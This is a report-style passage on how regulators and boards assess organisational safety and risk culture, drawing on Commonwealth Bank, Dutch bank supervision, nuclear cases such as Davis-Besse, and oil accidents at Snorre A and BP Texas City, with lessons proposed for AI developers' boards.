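Perhaps the most instructive finding for other boards is that staff felt able to raise problems but came to do so without expecting anyone to solve them. The bank had run a speak-up campaign since 2014, and it worked. Staff told the inquiry that they felt safe raising problems, and they logged more of them. However, relatively few thought that people dealt with issues before they became serious. Managers repeatedly extended deadlines and reopened issues they had marked as resolved. A director who asked whether staff felt safe reporting problems would have been told, truthfully, that they did,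 but would have learned more by asking how long the oldest serious problem had been open.

Staff seem to have found it harder to challenge a colleague than to log an issue. Many agreed that people often became defensive when others questioned their views. The inquiry's results differed more from the bank's own staff survey on this point than on any other. Staff may have been franker with outsiders than with their employer, or the scandal may have made them more critical. Either way, directors who had seen only the internal survey would have had too favourable a picture.

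Commonwealth Bank's board had a process for assessing culture, with a sound definition, a framework and some robust measures. APRA already required boards to form a view of their firm's risk culture, a more specific duty than the one in the UK Code. In 2014, the Ethics Centre, an outside body, told the bank that it referred to its values when convenient. The board's 2017 report on risk culture quoted outside reviews, but the actions it proposed dealt with policies and frameworks and did not address the problems those reviews had raised.

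### The capital penalty and the remedies

On 1 May 2018, APRA (2018) added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement. Unlike with a fine, the bank kept the money, but it had to hold it as a cushion against losses, which made it costly to leave the problems unsolved. APRA said the addition would remain until APRA was satisfied that the bank had dealt with the panel's recommendations.

The bank also signed a legally enforceable undertaking. It had 60 days to agree a plan with APRA that named an executive responsible for each action, according to Commonwealth Bank (2018). An independent reviewer approved by APRA would report on progress every three months. The bank also told APRA how the findings would affect the pay of current and former executives.

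Only four of the panel's 35 recommendations come under the heading of culture, although the panel considered culture central to the bank's failings. Most concern governance and accountability. For example, the panel recommended that the people responsible for a serious audit finding answer to the audit committee in person, and that the board receive reports on customer complaints.

The panel saw improvement before it published its report. A new chair had taken over in 2017, directors had begun to receive the full red reports, and board members described a new philosophy of "don't tell me, show me". APRA reduced the capital addition in November 2020, and the bank completed its plan the following year. In Commonwealth Bank's *Prudential Inquiry update 13th report* (2021), the chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the task was now to show that the changes would last. The plan had taken more than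 three years, which is quick compared with the more than ten years that, according to the panel, industries such as oil, nuclear power and aviation had typically needed to build a strong safety culture.

### APRA's surveys across firms

APRA wanted other firms to learn from the case, so it asked the largest ones for written self-assessments endorsed by their boards. It later began surveying employees directly. Firms can survey their own staff, but a regulator can ask employees at many firms the same questions and compare the answers.

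APRA's pilot survey of risk culture, described in its *Transforming risk culture*, went to about 11,600 employees of ten general insurers in early 2021. On average, 62% replied, but APRA discarded the answers of the 20% of respondents who failed an attention check. Guerdon Associates notes in *APRA shares insights from its new risk culture survey* that the insurers with lower participation had the strongest results. If unhappy staff are less likely to reply, their absence may partly explain a high score.

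Later that year, APRA invited about 165,500 employees of 18 banks and other deposit-takers to take part. The response rate was 42% at the five largest banks and 59% at the rest, and far fewer people failed the attention check. The results, in APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture*, are most useful where they compare groups within a firm:

| Subject | Executives | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
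| Resources for improving risk management | Three-quarters thought them sufficient | Legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive |
| Safety in speaking up | More positive | Staff who manage nobody scored 8% lower |
| Challenge to leaders' decisions | Thought it appropriate | Staff who manage nobody were less convinced |

Boards hear mainly from executives, so these gaps suggest that the information boards receive is likely to be too optimistic. APRA called the lower scores from legal, risk and compliance staff a common pattern. But in its own pilot, staff in those functions had been among the most positive at the insurers. A board should therefore find out what explains such a gap at its own company before assuming that the risk staff are right.

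For most of the banks, low scores appeared in areas where APRA's supervisors had already seen weaknesses. This is some evidence that the scores reflect real problems. It also means that a well-informed supervisor may learn little new from a survey, although a part-time director, who sees much less of the firm, could still learn a lot. APRA says that the survey alone cannot determine a firm's risk culture, and that it represents employees' views, not APRA's own assessment. By late 2022, APRA had also surveyed 33 more insurers and pension funds.

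### Does this kind of supervision prevent failures?

The Dutch central bank, DNB, believes that its programme of board examinations works, but the evidence in its book does not show this. An independent consultancy evaluated the programme by interviewing board members of nine financial institutions, experts and other interested parties, who praised the method and the examiners' professionalism. These interviews show how people received the examinations, but not whether fewer firms got into trouble. Directors also have reason to avoid criticising their own supervisor.

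DNB also reports that supervisory boards began to hold managers to account for culture and intervened more readily when a management board worked badly. Some board members lost their jobs. Most firms with high-risk behaviour took what DNB considered decisive action. These changes suggest that DNB influenced the firms, but they are DNB's own observations, and outsiders cannot check them because DNB does not name the firms.

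The book also draws on academic research, including a review of 55 papers, most of which found a link between culture and company performance. DNB recognises that culture can affect performance and performance can affect culture. At Commonwealth Bank, for example, years of excellent results helped to produce the complacency that the panel criticised.

A proper test would compare the firms that DNB examined with similar firms that it did not, over many years. Even that would be difficult, because DNB tends to pick firms that look troubled, which might do worse than others afterwards even if the examinations helped them.

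The Australian case offers limited evidence that ordinary supervision can change what directors look at much faster than it changes the bank itself. In December 2015, APRA reviewed how Commonwealth Bank managed operational risk and found several gaps in its controls. The board began to receive regular reports on problems that had been open since 2013 only after this review. Nine months later, the third red report on money laundering found many of the old faults still in place.

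### Maijoor's caution about culture

Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at DNB, is wary of giving culture too much attention. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, he argues that behaviour is what matters in the end, and that governance affects it. For instance, staff may be less willing to speak up about problems if the chief executive is also the dominant shareholder. He has also seen executive boards whose members were supposed to act as equals, although the small print gave some more rights than others.

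Maijoor says he is reluctant to assess the personal styles of top managers and how they interact on the board. Yet much of DNB's 2015 book is about doing this, and its *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* describes group dynamics and mindset as part of DNB's work. Maijoor's main reason is legal. A supervisor must connect its actions to its powers over a bank's financial soundness, which is hard to do with a judgement about someone's personality. He adds that supervisors sometimes hesitate to act because they may lose in court.

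A company's own board does not have to prove that the company's finances are at risk before it dismisses a chief executive whose manner silences everyone else. So the legal part of Maijoor's caution gives directors no reason to ignore how people behave in meetings.

His point about governance does apply to them. Directors can read a voting agreement or a reporting line in an afternoon and change some of them within weeks, but they may spend years trying to change a mindset. If the head of safety at an AI developer reports to the executive who promised the launch date, the board should fix that before it commissions a study of why the safety team is quiet. If a founder has enough votes to remove the directors, that may explain why they don't speak up in board meetings better than anyone's personality does.

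But formal arrangements can also fail, as the overlapping committees at Commonwealth Bank did. After changing a reporting line, a board still has to find out whether bad news now gets through. One practical way is to follow a real decision from start to finish, as DNB does.

Another of Maijoor's observations fits AI developers well. He says people who come into finance from technology companies are quick to solve problems, but some like to start, see what happens and correct course later. He considers this unsuitable for many of the issues regulated firms face. He has also seen changes in a few key positions transform how a firm operates, so he takes DNB's vetting of senior appointments very seriously.

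## Nuclear power: how safety culture is assessed, and the Davis-Besse failure

Nuclear regulators began to assess safety culture well before bank supervisors did, and they publish their procedures in detail. A nuclear operator can invite assessors from the IAEA, and it opens its plants to experienced staff from other operators. If its performance declines, government inspectors may also study its culture. In the United States, much of this work dates from after 2002, when workers found severe damage to the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, even though the plant had received good ratings.

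### What the ratings missed at Davis-Besse

In 2002, the power company FirstEnergy ran the Davis-Besse plant on the shore of Lake Erie. The plant's reactor sits in a steel vessel, and metal tubes called nozzles pass through the vessel's lid to the machinery that moves the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps regulate the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity about the size of a football beside it. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water, and it was not designed to do so.

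The leak had gone on for years and left many traces. Staff found boric acid on the lid during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000, but did not remove all of it. By 2000 some of it was rust-coloured. Filters in the radiation monitors began to clog so fast that staff had to change them every few days, and boric acid built up in the air coolers. Engineers had asked since the early 1990s for larger openings for inspecting and cleaning the lid, but managers kept postponing the work.

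People always assumed that the deposits had a harmless source, the joints above the lid, which had leaked before. Like the seal erosion on *Challenger*, the deposits came to seem normal, and the reactor kept running.

In August 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to check their nozzles for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but agreed to a shutdown in mid-February instead. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

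Until then, the regulator had considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and its colour-coded ratings for the plant were green, the best available. Those ratings drew on figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. A plant that postpones repairs to keep running can score well on these for a long time. The industry's own reviewers had not found the corrosion either.

FirstEnergy's investigation concluded that managers had put production first, done the minimum that regulators required and come to accept equipment in poor condition. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) also lists Davis-Besse among the events to which a weak safety culture contributed. Both judgements were made in hindsight, and investigators who know that an event ended badly tend to find a bad culture behind it. But the postponed repairs and clogged filters were on record beforehand, and a director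 could have asked about them without knowing any metallurgy. At an AI developer, a comparable sign might be a monitoring tool that raises so many alarms that engineers keep making it less sensitive.

The reactor stayed shut for two years. When the regulator let it restart in March 2004, it ordered FirstEnergy to bring in independent assessors every year for five years. They had to examine how staff operated the plant, the quality of the engineering, how well the company fixed known problems, and safety culture. Assessing these together makes it hard for a company to use a good survey score to hide a growing list of unrepaired faults.

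### How an international team assesses a plant

The IAEA will assess an operator's safety culture if the operator asks. The IAEA's *Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA)* describes a visit of two to three weeks by at least two safety culture experts, with more for a large organisation. The experts use interviews, questionnaires, focus groups, document reviews and observation.

In its 2016 guide for companies that assess themselves, the IAEA explains why assessors first describe the culture without judging it, and only then compare it with a standard. For example, an assessor would record that four of the five morning meetings opened with the output figures before judging whether managers care more about output than safety. An assessor who starts with the judgement will probably notice mainly what supports it. The IAEA also warns that staff become defensive when an assessment looks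 like a search for faults, and that such a search picks up only the shallow part of a culture.

To build the description, the assessors analyse the results of each method separately. Like DNB's examiners, they each work alone before the team combines their themes. In one of the guide's examples, one focus group shows clear boundaries between operations and maintenance staff, another shows friction between planners and maintenance supervisors, and members of a third compete for the plant manager's attention while the younger staff say little. Together, these observations suggest that the plant's departments are separate, coordinate badly and do little to bring in newcomers, even if no participant said so.

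The team then sets its themes from the focus groups beside those from the other methods and looks for places where they disagree. Each method has known weaknesses, which the guide sets out:

- Staff may have written documents mainly to satisfy a regulator.
- Observers tend to notice only what relates to their own speciality.
- Interviewees may suspect that the interviewer represents management.
- In a focus group, one dominant person can silence the rest.

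The team turns to the standard only after this. For years the IAEA, industry bodies and national regulators each had their own standard, with similar aims but different structures. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* reports that the agency began to merge them in 2016. The result, the Harmonised Safety Culture Model, describes the traits of a strong safety culture, such as a questioning attitude and a high level of trust.

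Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts the harmonised model as a suitable framework but has doubts about surveys built on it, citing research in which several of the model's attributes did not relate to the headings they were supposed to belong to. A survey that adds up answers under those headings could therefore produce a precise score that doesn't measure a single, coherent trait.

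The visiting team discusses its findings with senior managers throughout the visit, gives them a detailed report soon afterwards and normally returns after 18 to 24 months to check progress. Commonwealth Bank's audit committee relied on summaries. To avoid doing the same, a board should ask for the report itself and an hour with the assessors.

### When American inspectors step in

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also studies operators' safety cultures itself, but only after a plant has performed badly. Every quarter, it places each plant in one of five columns based on inspection findings and performance figures. The fifth column is for unacceptable performance. The NRC studies culture as part of its inspection for plants in the fourth column, using Procedure 95003.02, which it reissued in April 2025.

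The inspectors first read the operator's explanation of each failure that prompted the inspection and decide independently whether weak culture played a part. They also read the operator's third-party assessment to decide which departments and traits need most attention. They must still cover every trait on the NRC's list, using at least two methods for each, with at least two people collecting information independently. The NRC treats a finding as valid if different methods give consistent results, and as reliable if different assessors do.

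The assessors use interviews or focus groups, observations of work, and case studies of specific events. They choose focus group members at random, so managers cannot select only contented employees. Control room staff, who cannot all leave their posts at once, can talk to an assessor alone or in pairs. Anyone else who wants to speak to the team may contact it.

Observers can gather some of the evidence by counting how often supervisors mention deadlines and how often they mention safety. They can count the same things in managers' emails. An assessor at an AI developer could easily do this with the minutes of launch meetings, though a company that knew about the count could soon learn to mention safety more often.

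The documents that the NRC asks for would be harder to dress up. They include:

- outside and internal assessments of the organisation from the past five years
- a sample of staff performance reviews, with names removed
- the basis for managers' pay and bonuses
- a year of minutes from senior management meetings and from meetings about budgets
- messages between managers and staff about major reorganisations

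Inspectors check whether performance reviews balance safety and production as the company's own guidance says they should. They count low morale or dislike of a manager's style as a cultural weakness only if it affects safety. This rule is useful for any board, because staff can be unhappy with their pay or office and still report every failed test.

The NRC is most concerned when an assessment finds that senior managers' attitudes and behaviour contradict the traits, that one critical department, such as operations, is weak on several traits, or that most departments are weak on several.

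However, a weak safety culture does not in itself break the NRC's rules. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the regulator's 2011 policy statement praised a positive safety culture without requiring operators to have one. Inspectors therefore report weak culture as a contributor to poor performance. A more serious limitation is that only poor performance triggers the assessment. Davis-Besse had green ratings until workers found the cavity, so a procedure like this one would not have triggered an assessment before then.

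### What the British regulator expects

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects operators to assess their safety culture regularly, even when performance is good. Its *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025) tells inspectors to confirm that each operator assesses its own culture in depth at least every five years and commissions an independent assessment at least every ten. Between these assessments, the operator should run a short survey every year.

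ONR favours starting with a survey and then using interviews, focus groups and observation to find out what the answers mean. If one site scores far above the others, for example, assessors go there and ask why. A survey alone is unlikely to meet ONR's standard unless it is a repeat survey used to track progress after a fuller assessment.

Guidance differs on how many people need to answer a survey. Britain's ONR considers more than 30% adequate when an operator invites its whole workforce, while the IAEA guide says that a rate below 70% can make the results less valid. The 38% response rate at the German plant that Schöbel and colleagues studied would be adequate by ONR's standard but falls below the IAEA's threshold.

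The two regulators also choose interviewees differently. The NRC selects them at random, whereas ONR wants assessors to invite the people likely to offer the most insight and to keep going until they hear nothing new. ONR estimates that an experienced assessor may need eight focus groups or 16 individual interviews for this. It rules out relying only on volunteers, because people who prefer not to take part often have the most useful things to say. Random selection protects better against managers who want to steer the result, but it could easily miss the two or three people who saw the crucial test, so an AI developer's board could ask for both methods.

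ONR says assessors should be "culturally distinct" from the company, because people inside a culture share its assumptions and find them hard to see. An internal audit team would need outside members to meet this standard, so the auditors at Leeds Building Society would not have met it on their own. ONR also departs from the IAEA's requirement that companies use "recognised" experts, arguing that some people gain recognition by marketing themselves well.

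The regulator has its own survey, which all 17 licensed nuclear operators in Great Britain helped develop. It covers senior leadership, line management, accountability, challenge, reporting, and how far employees feel valued and engaged. ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2025) reports that in the first results, staff rated line managers significantly higher than senior leaders, with a particularly large gap on consistency. This matters to boards because staff who trust their line manager may answer a survey positively overall while doubting the executives the board appoints.

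### A British case, before and after

ONR's inspectors sometimes assess culture themselves, usually when poor safety performance has raised a specific concern. They concentrate on one or two of the six subjects in the survey. ONR's *Methods for assessing culture and diagnosing organisational problems* (2024) tells them to check first whether they have found the real problem or only a symptom. In one of its examples, a company cannot get staff to report more incidents. Focus groups suggest that workers do not believe their leaders care about safety. If so, setting a target for the number of reports would not address the cause.

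*Influencing improvements in safety culture using qualitative research methods* (Shaw, 2021) describes a case at an unnamed nuclear operator. In 2018, after repeated breaches of safety rules, inspectors held focus groups and interviews with staff. Participants believed that managers put the work schedule ahead of safety, and most felt actively disengaged from their work. The company then spent about two years trying to improve.

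The inspectors returned in late 2020, after three days' training in interviewing and related methods. They planned five focus groups, one each for front-line workers, first-line managers, middle managers, union safety representatives and the staff leading the culture change. People of the same rank may speak more freely together. The inspectors also interviewed managers by video and watched work on day and late shifts. One inspector had to take two induction courses to get onto the site, and used them as evidence of what the company taught newcomers.

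They then sorted everything people had said under headings taken from academic research and added new headings where the material didn't fit. A divide between workers and managers ran through all of it, which a questionnaire would probably have missed. The two groups called each other "the blue hats" and "the white hats", after the colours of their helmets, and talked about each other as separate tribes.

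The inspectors found that staff now thought managers were more committed to safety in all six areas examined, including communication and how managers allocated resources. Staff did not think the company had become noticeably fairer in its decisions or rewards. This mixed result is more believable than a uniformly good one. But Shaw is an ONR inspector, two of the assessors had worked on the first study, and pandemic restrictions kept some focus groups smaller than planned. The inspectors were not sure they had heard everything. The study also measured what staff thought of safety at the plant and did not establish whether they broke fewer rules.

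ONR has applied some of this scrutiny to itself. Alliance Manchester Business School's *An Independent Culture Assessment of the Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2023) compared several kinds of evidence about ONR's culture. The school also developed ONR's survey and trained its inspectors, so the assessors were outside academics with existing ties to ONR.

Investigators usually notice a poor culture only after an accident, so between assessments ONR inspectors now also record weak signals from all the companies they visit and look at them together (Sugden, 2024, *Using Cultural "Warning Flags" within the Office for Nuclear Regulation*). The deposits, filters and postponed repairs at Davis-Besse were signals of this kind, and each looked minor by itself.

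### Reviews by other operators

Operators also inspect each other. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Operators around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), after Chernobyl. Their review teams include experienced people on loan from other plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to mislead with a polished presentation.

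INPO gives each American plant an overall rating and reports the results in confidence to the company's chief executive. The chief executives meet every year, so a poor rating is embarrassing in front of peers whose opinion they value. It can also raise the company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account.

This puts pressure on chief executives, but part-time directors may learn the result only from the chief executive, which is awkward if the reviewers' main criticism is of that person. A board can deal with this by requiring the full report and meeting the review team's leader without managers present.

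Reviews can also cover the head office, where executives set budgets and priorities. The IAEA's *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022) apply the agency's peer reviews to the corporate functions of companies that run nuclear plants. These corporate reviews may be the closest nuclear model for AI developers, because AI developers make their riskiest decisions in offices and meetings.

Confidentiality makes staff more candid with reviewers but leaves outsiders with little to judge by. The IAEA keeps a database of results from its operational safety reviews since 1991, according to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025). The database contains only reviews that are no longer restricted, and the IAEA shares it on request within the nuclear industry. WANO adds that companies building new plants may not know about it, and that nobody has systematically collected the lessons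 from reviews of new plants.

### Do survey scores track how well a plant runs?

The best evidence comes from *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), which reports a survey of almost the whole American nuclear industry. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO. In the summer of 2010, they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to take part. Of the 6,333 invited, 48% responded, which gave 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, an average of 46 per site.

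Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers kept 60 of the original 110 statements and sorted them into nine subjects, including management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and questioning attitude. They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and –1 means that one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The table gives the correlations for the overall culture score and seven of the measures. An asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

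| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | –0.37* | –0.27* |
| Concerns that staff took to the NRC | –0.21 | –0.36* |
| Inspection findings that the NRC linked to culture | –0.39* | –0.20 |
| Impurities in plant systems | –0.27* | –0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | –0.36* | –0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | –0.11 | –0.31* |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 | –0.25 |

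Sites with better culture scores generally had fewer problems. The scores shared about 14% of their variation with unplanned shutdowns in 2010 and about 7% in 2011 (these figures are the squared correlations). If both measures followed a bell curve, a director comparing two plants could predict that the one with the worse culture score would have more unplanned shutdowns the next year, and would be right about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

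Almost all staff agreed that raising concerns was their own responsibility. The average score for that subject was 6.54 out of 7, but it was only weakly related to most of the performance measures. Management commitment, which included whether the plant rewarded people for reporting safety issues, had the lowest average, at 5.07, and a correlation of –0.44 with the 2010 inspection findings. An AI developer would therefore learn more by asking employees what happens to people who report a problem than by asking whether they care about safety.

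The correlations cannot show that culture caused the difference. Staff at a plant that keeps shutting down may rate its culture poorly because of the shutdowns. A lack of money could damage both equipment and morale. The link with the following year's results is a little more persuasive, but a plant that ran badly in 2010 was probably more likely than others to run badly in 2011 whatever its culture. The correlations with shutdowns and impurities are better evidence than the correlation with findings that inspectors attribute to culture, because those inspectors are partly measuring the same thing as the survey.

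Morrow and colleagues also had no serious accidents to study, since these are extremely rare, so they used smaller events instead. At Davis-Besse, the figures for such events looked good while acid was eating through the reactor lid. A survey that predicts ordinary performance figures like these might therefore miss the same danger.

Morrow and colleagues review earlier studies from other industries, which also give mixed results over time. A five-year study of one group of workers found that safety climate led to safer behaviour, which led to fewer accidents a year later, but that climate alone did not predict the next year's accidents. A board should look more closely when a score falls, but should not take a high score as proof that the developer is safe.

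### What this costs, and what an AI developer could use

The methods are cheap by the standards of companies that build reactors or train large AI models.

| Assessment | People | Time or evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment by the IAEA | At least two experts | Two to three weeks | At the operator's request |
| Self-assessment under the IAEA guide | A team of 8 to 12, including a safety culture specialist | All five methods, at least at first | Typically every two to three years |
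| Inspection by the NRC | At least two assessors for each trait | At least two methods for each trait | After poor performance |
| Independent assessment to the standard of ONR | Experts from outside the company's culture | A survey, plus about eight focus groups or 16 interviews | At least every ten years |

Two experts working for three weeks would spend six person-weeks on the assessment, not counting preparation, the report and the follow-up visit. Employees would spend more time on it than the experts. ONR's focus groups have 6 to 12 members each, so eight groups would involve 48 to 96 people for one session each. At an AI developer with 1,000 employees, that is less than a tenth of the staff.

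Most of the technique would transfer to AI developers, and the assessors would not need to judge whether a test was well designed. In the invented case of the 1 June launch, the board could hire two outside assessors and let them choose whom to interview. For each of the last three releases, the assessors would read the test results and minutes, and ask the evaluators and launch managers separately what happened after each failed test. They would also check what staff had earned bonuses for. They would record their findings before comparing them with the company's safety framework, and report to the part-time directors as well as the chief executive.

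AI developers would need to be assessed more often. A nuclear plant may run the same reactor for 40 years, while an AI developer can double its staff and replace its main product several times before a ten-year assessment is due. A full assessment every year or two, with a smaller one after any serious incident, would be more realistic.

AI developers also lack a standard as widely accepted as the nuclear one. Nuclear assessors know what counts as good practice in a control room, and staff can shut the reactor down when in doubt. AI developers disagree about which tests a model should pass, and delaying a launch does not remove the risk if employees are already using the model inside the company. Employees might follow every written procedure and still miss a danger that the procedures do not cover. Directors could start by writing down a few behaviours they expect, for example that no one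 with a stake in the launch date overrules a failed test, and asking the assessors to check the company against them.

Experienced peers would be harder to find. The American utilities that founded INPO mostly served different regions, so they could lend each other staff without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so they would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers read their test results. Former employees, academics and retired nuclear assessors could fill some places on a review team. However, a nuclear assessor might not recognise that an AI safety test had become a formality, so they would need to work alongside someone who had run such tests.

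There are also too few AI developers, perhaps a dozen, to repeat the study by Morrow and colleagues. Its 63 nuclear sites were just enough to reveal modest correlations, and only because every plant counted its shutdowns and errors in the same way. With so few developers and no common way of counting failures, nobody can yet say which survey answers, if any, correlate with safer models.

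## Employee surveys before and after accidents at BP, Transocean and Statoil

Oil companies also survey their staff about safety, and a few have done so not long before or after a major accident. At Statoil, a survey produced favourable results about a year before a gas blowout. At Transocean, outside investigators recorded workers' fear of reprisals five weeks before their rig exploded. BP's refinery staff answered a survey on process safety after an explosion killed 15 people. These cases are too few to show how often surveys mislead. But investigators examined all three companies closely after the accidents, so a board can compare what staff said with what went wrong.

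### A favourable survey on Snorre A

On 28 November 2004, gas escaped from a well under Snorre A, a North Sea platform run by the Norwegian oil company Statoil (now Equinor). Workers were pulling a length of casing, the steel pipe that lines a well, and the movement sucked in gas from the reservoir (Equinor, 2005). The gas passed through a worn section of the outer casing and came up through the seabed beneath the platform, where it could have ignited with about 200 people on board.

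Helicopters took most of them to nearby platforms. About 35 stayed behind, and according to World Oil (2008) they broke several safety rules to restore the main power, then pumped heavy drilling mud into the well until the flow stopped. Nobody was hurt, but TerraDaily (2005) reported that Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority considered it one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian shelf, and Statoil was fined 10 million euros.

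Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture in 2003, and Antonsen's *Assessing Safety Culture* compared the results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. In the survey, staff had said that people followed procedures and reported incidents. *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (Strauch, 2015) says the investigators found much less of both. Statoil's own inquiry blamed inadequate planning, a poor appreciation of the risk and a failure to follow the company's governing documents (*Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*, Oil & Gas Journal).

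Antonsen suggests that staff had become complacent and no longer noticed some of the hazards around them. A questionnaire collects only what respondents are aware of. If everyone on a shift skips the same step, they may honestly agree that they follow the procedures, because they no longer think of that step as part of the procedure. Antonsen concludes that basic assumptions, the deepest of Schein's three levels, are "impossible to grasp through survey results", and that outsiders have to uncover them together with the people who hold them. At an AI developer, evaluators who always shorten a test when a launch is near might sincerely report that the company completes every required test.

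This argument depends on the investigators having described the platform more accurately than its staff did. Antonsen thinks they did, because a company that has nearly lost a platform is highly motivated to find out why, and its investigation is more thorough than a routine survey. However, these investigators worked with hindsight, like those at Davis-Besse. Strauch, who worked for the American accident investigation agency, quotes a journal editorial complaining that investigators find it "convenient" to blame an inadequate safety culture. The crew also didn't know about some of the causes. Another company, Saga Petroleum, had built the platform and drilled the well, and a survey of the people working there in 2003 could hardly have revealed the problems Saga had left.

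### The same result in a helicopter squadron

A second, unplanned comparison comes from a Dutch air force squadron whose staff answered a safety culture survey in September 2013. In October, one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing after a training flight. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compares the survey with the official accident report.

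The survey was more detailed than the one on Snorre A, which had used a five-point scale. For each of 28 items, respondents read five descriptions of behaviour and chose the one closest to their own workplace. The descriptions ranged from the least to the most mature culture, but they were neutrally worded and listed in random order so that the "right" answer was hard to spot.

Most respondents chose descriptions in which people recognise their own limits and compensate for them. In the accident report, by contrast, a marshaller on the ground was irritated by the crew's choice of parking spot and walked off, which irritated the co-pilot. The co-pilot then noticed the light post but did not mention it, and the crew did not discuss the decision to taxi straight on. The survey was more favourable than the report on most of the seven subjects that Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues compared.

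The title of their paper claims too much, since one accident cannot show that surveys predict anything, directly or inversely. The researchers also compared a whole squadron's usual habits with what one crew did in a few minutes. The survey did contain a warning that a commander who read only the overall pattern would have missed. On one of the two items about learning from past incidents, the largest group of respondents (39%) chose the least mature description, and the investigators found that a similar accident had happened three years earlier.

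Questionnaires and interviews gave different results in the same 2010 assessment of Norway's rail administration. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, argues from this that questionnaires alone are not enough. A follow-up in 2011 found that the administration had worked hard on improvements, but that these had much the same organisational faults they were meant to fix. Statoil's improvements also fell short. After a well incident on its Gullfaks C platform in 2010, the regulator ordered follow-up studies, and the research institute IRIS (2011) had to analyse why the measures taken after Snorre A had not had the desired effect there.

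Other research is more encouraging. Strauch reviews a study in which the offshore installations with the most favourable survey results had the fewest injuries, although the data were too limited to be more than suggestive. A study of shipping companies found that survey scores were related to accidents, near misses and inspection results as well as injuries, and the American nuclear survey found modest correlations with plant performance. Steijn (2024) considers the link between culture and performance still unproven. Several of the favourable studies test surveys against injury rates, but a low injury rate is poor evidence that a company can prevent an explosion, as the accident at BP's Texas City refinery showed.

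### What BP's injury rates concealed

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Contract workers had just returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating an excellent safety record, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent study of its safety culture. BP set up and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its members included a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a trade union safety specialist and Nancy Leveson, an engineer who had advised the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The panel studied BP's five US refineries and reported in January 2007.

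The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) centers on the distinction between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare and can kill many people at once. Handrails and protective boots reduce injuries from slips and falls, but they don't lower the risk from a corroded pipe or a broken alarm.

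BP had emphasised personal safety and significantly reduced its injury rates. It then mistook this improvement for evidence that process safety was acceptable too, which the panel concluded gave the company a false sense of confidence. The injury figures were accurate, so an audit of them would have found nothing wrong. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it tracked how often its chatbot gives offensive replies. That rate could fall every month even if the model would still help with a serious cyberattack.

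To avoid repeating BP's error, the panel gave refinery staff a survey specifically about process safety. It also interviewed refinery workers and corporate managers, held public meetings near the refineries, and reviewed documents. It sent technical consultants to inspect process safety at each site and met other companies to learn how they managed process safety.

The five refineries differed so much that an average would have described none of them well. The panel found a very positive, open and trusting environment at Cherry Point in Washington state, and a generally positive one at Carson in California. BP had not established such an environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, although Texas City and Whiting seemed to be improving.

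But the panel also found instances of poor operating discipline, tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency about serious risks at every refinery, including Cherry Point. Many surveys concentrate on trust and openness, and staff at Cherry Point could have rated both highly despite these problems. A board therefore needs to ask what people do about hazards as well as how freely they talk about them.

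The panel's report concentrates on weaknesses, so it isn't a balanced account of the company, and the panel did not set out to blame anyone for the explosion. It found that head office had overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, and that frequent changes of refinery manager appeared to have weakened leadership. It did not find enough evidence to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety.

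### BP's board and its independent expert

The panel considered leadership on process safety essential, "starting with the Board and going down", and found that BP had not provided it effectively. BP aimed for "no accidents, no harm to people" but had not made clear to managers and workers what this required of them. Refinery managers had wide discretion but no clear duties on process safety, and BP had not shown that it held executives accountable for results.

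One of the panel's ten recommendations was that BP's board monitor safety more closely. The Chemical Safety Board went further and asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. Such a director would be more likely to question why the board was looking at injury rates.

BP announced on the day of the report that it would implement the panel's recommendations, according to Reliable Plant. An independent expert then reported to the board on progress, but the expert's remit, like the panel's, covered refineries, not drilling.

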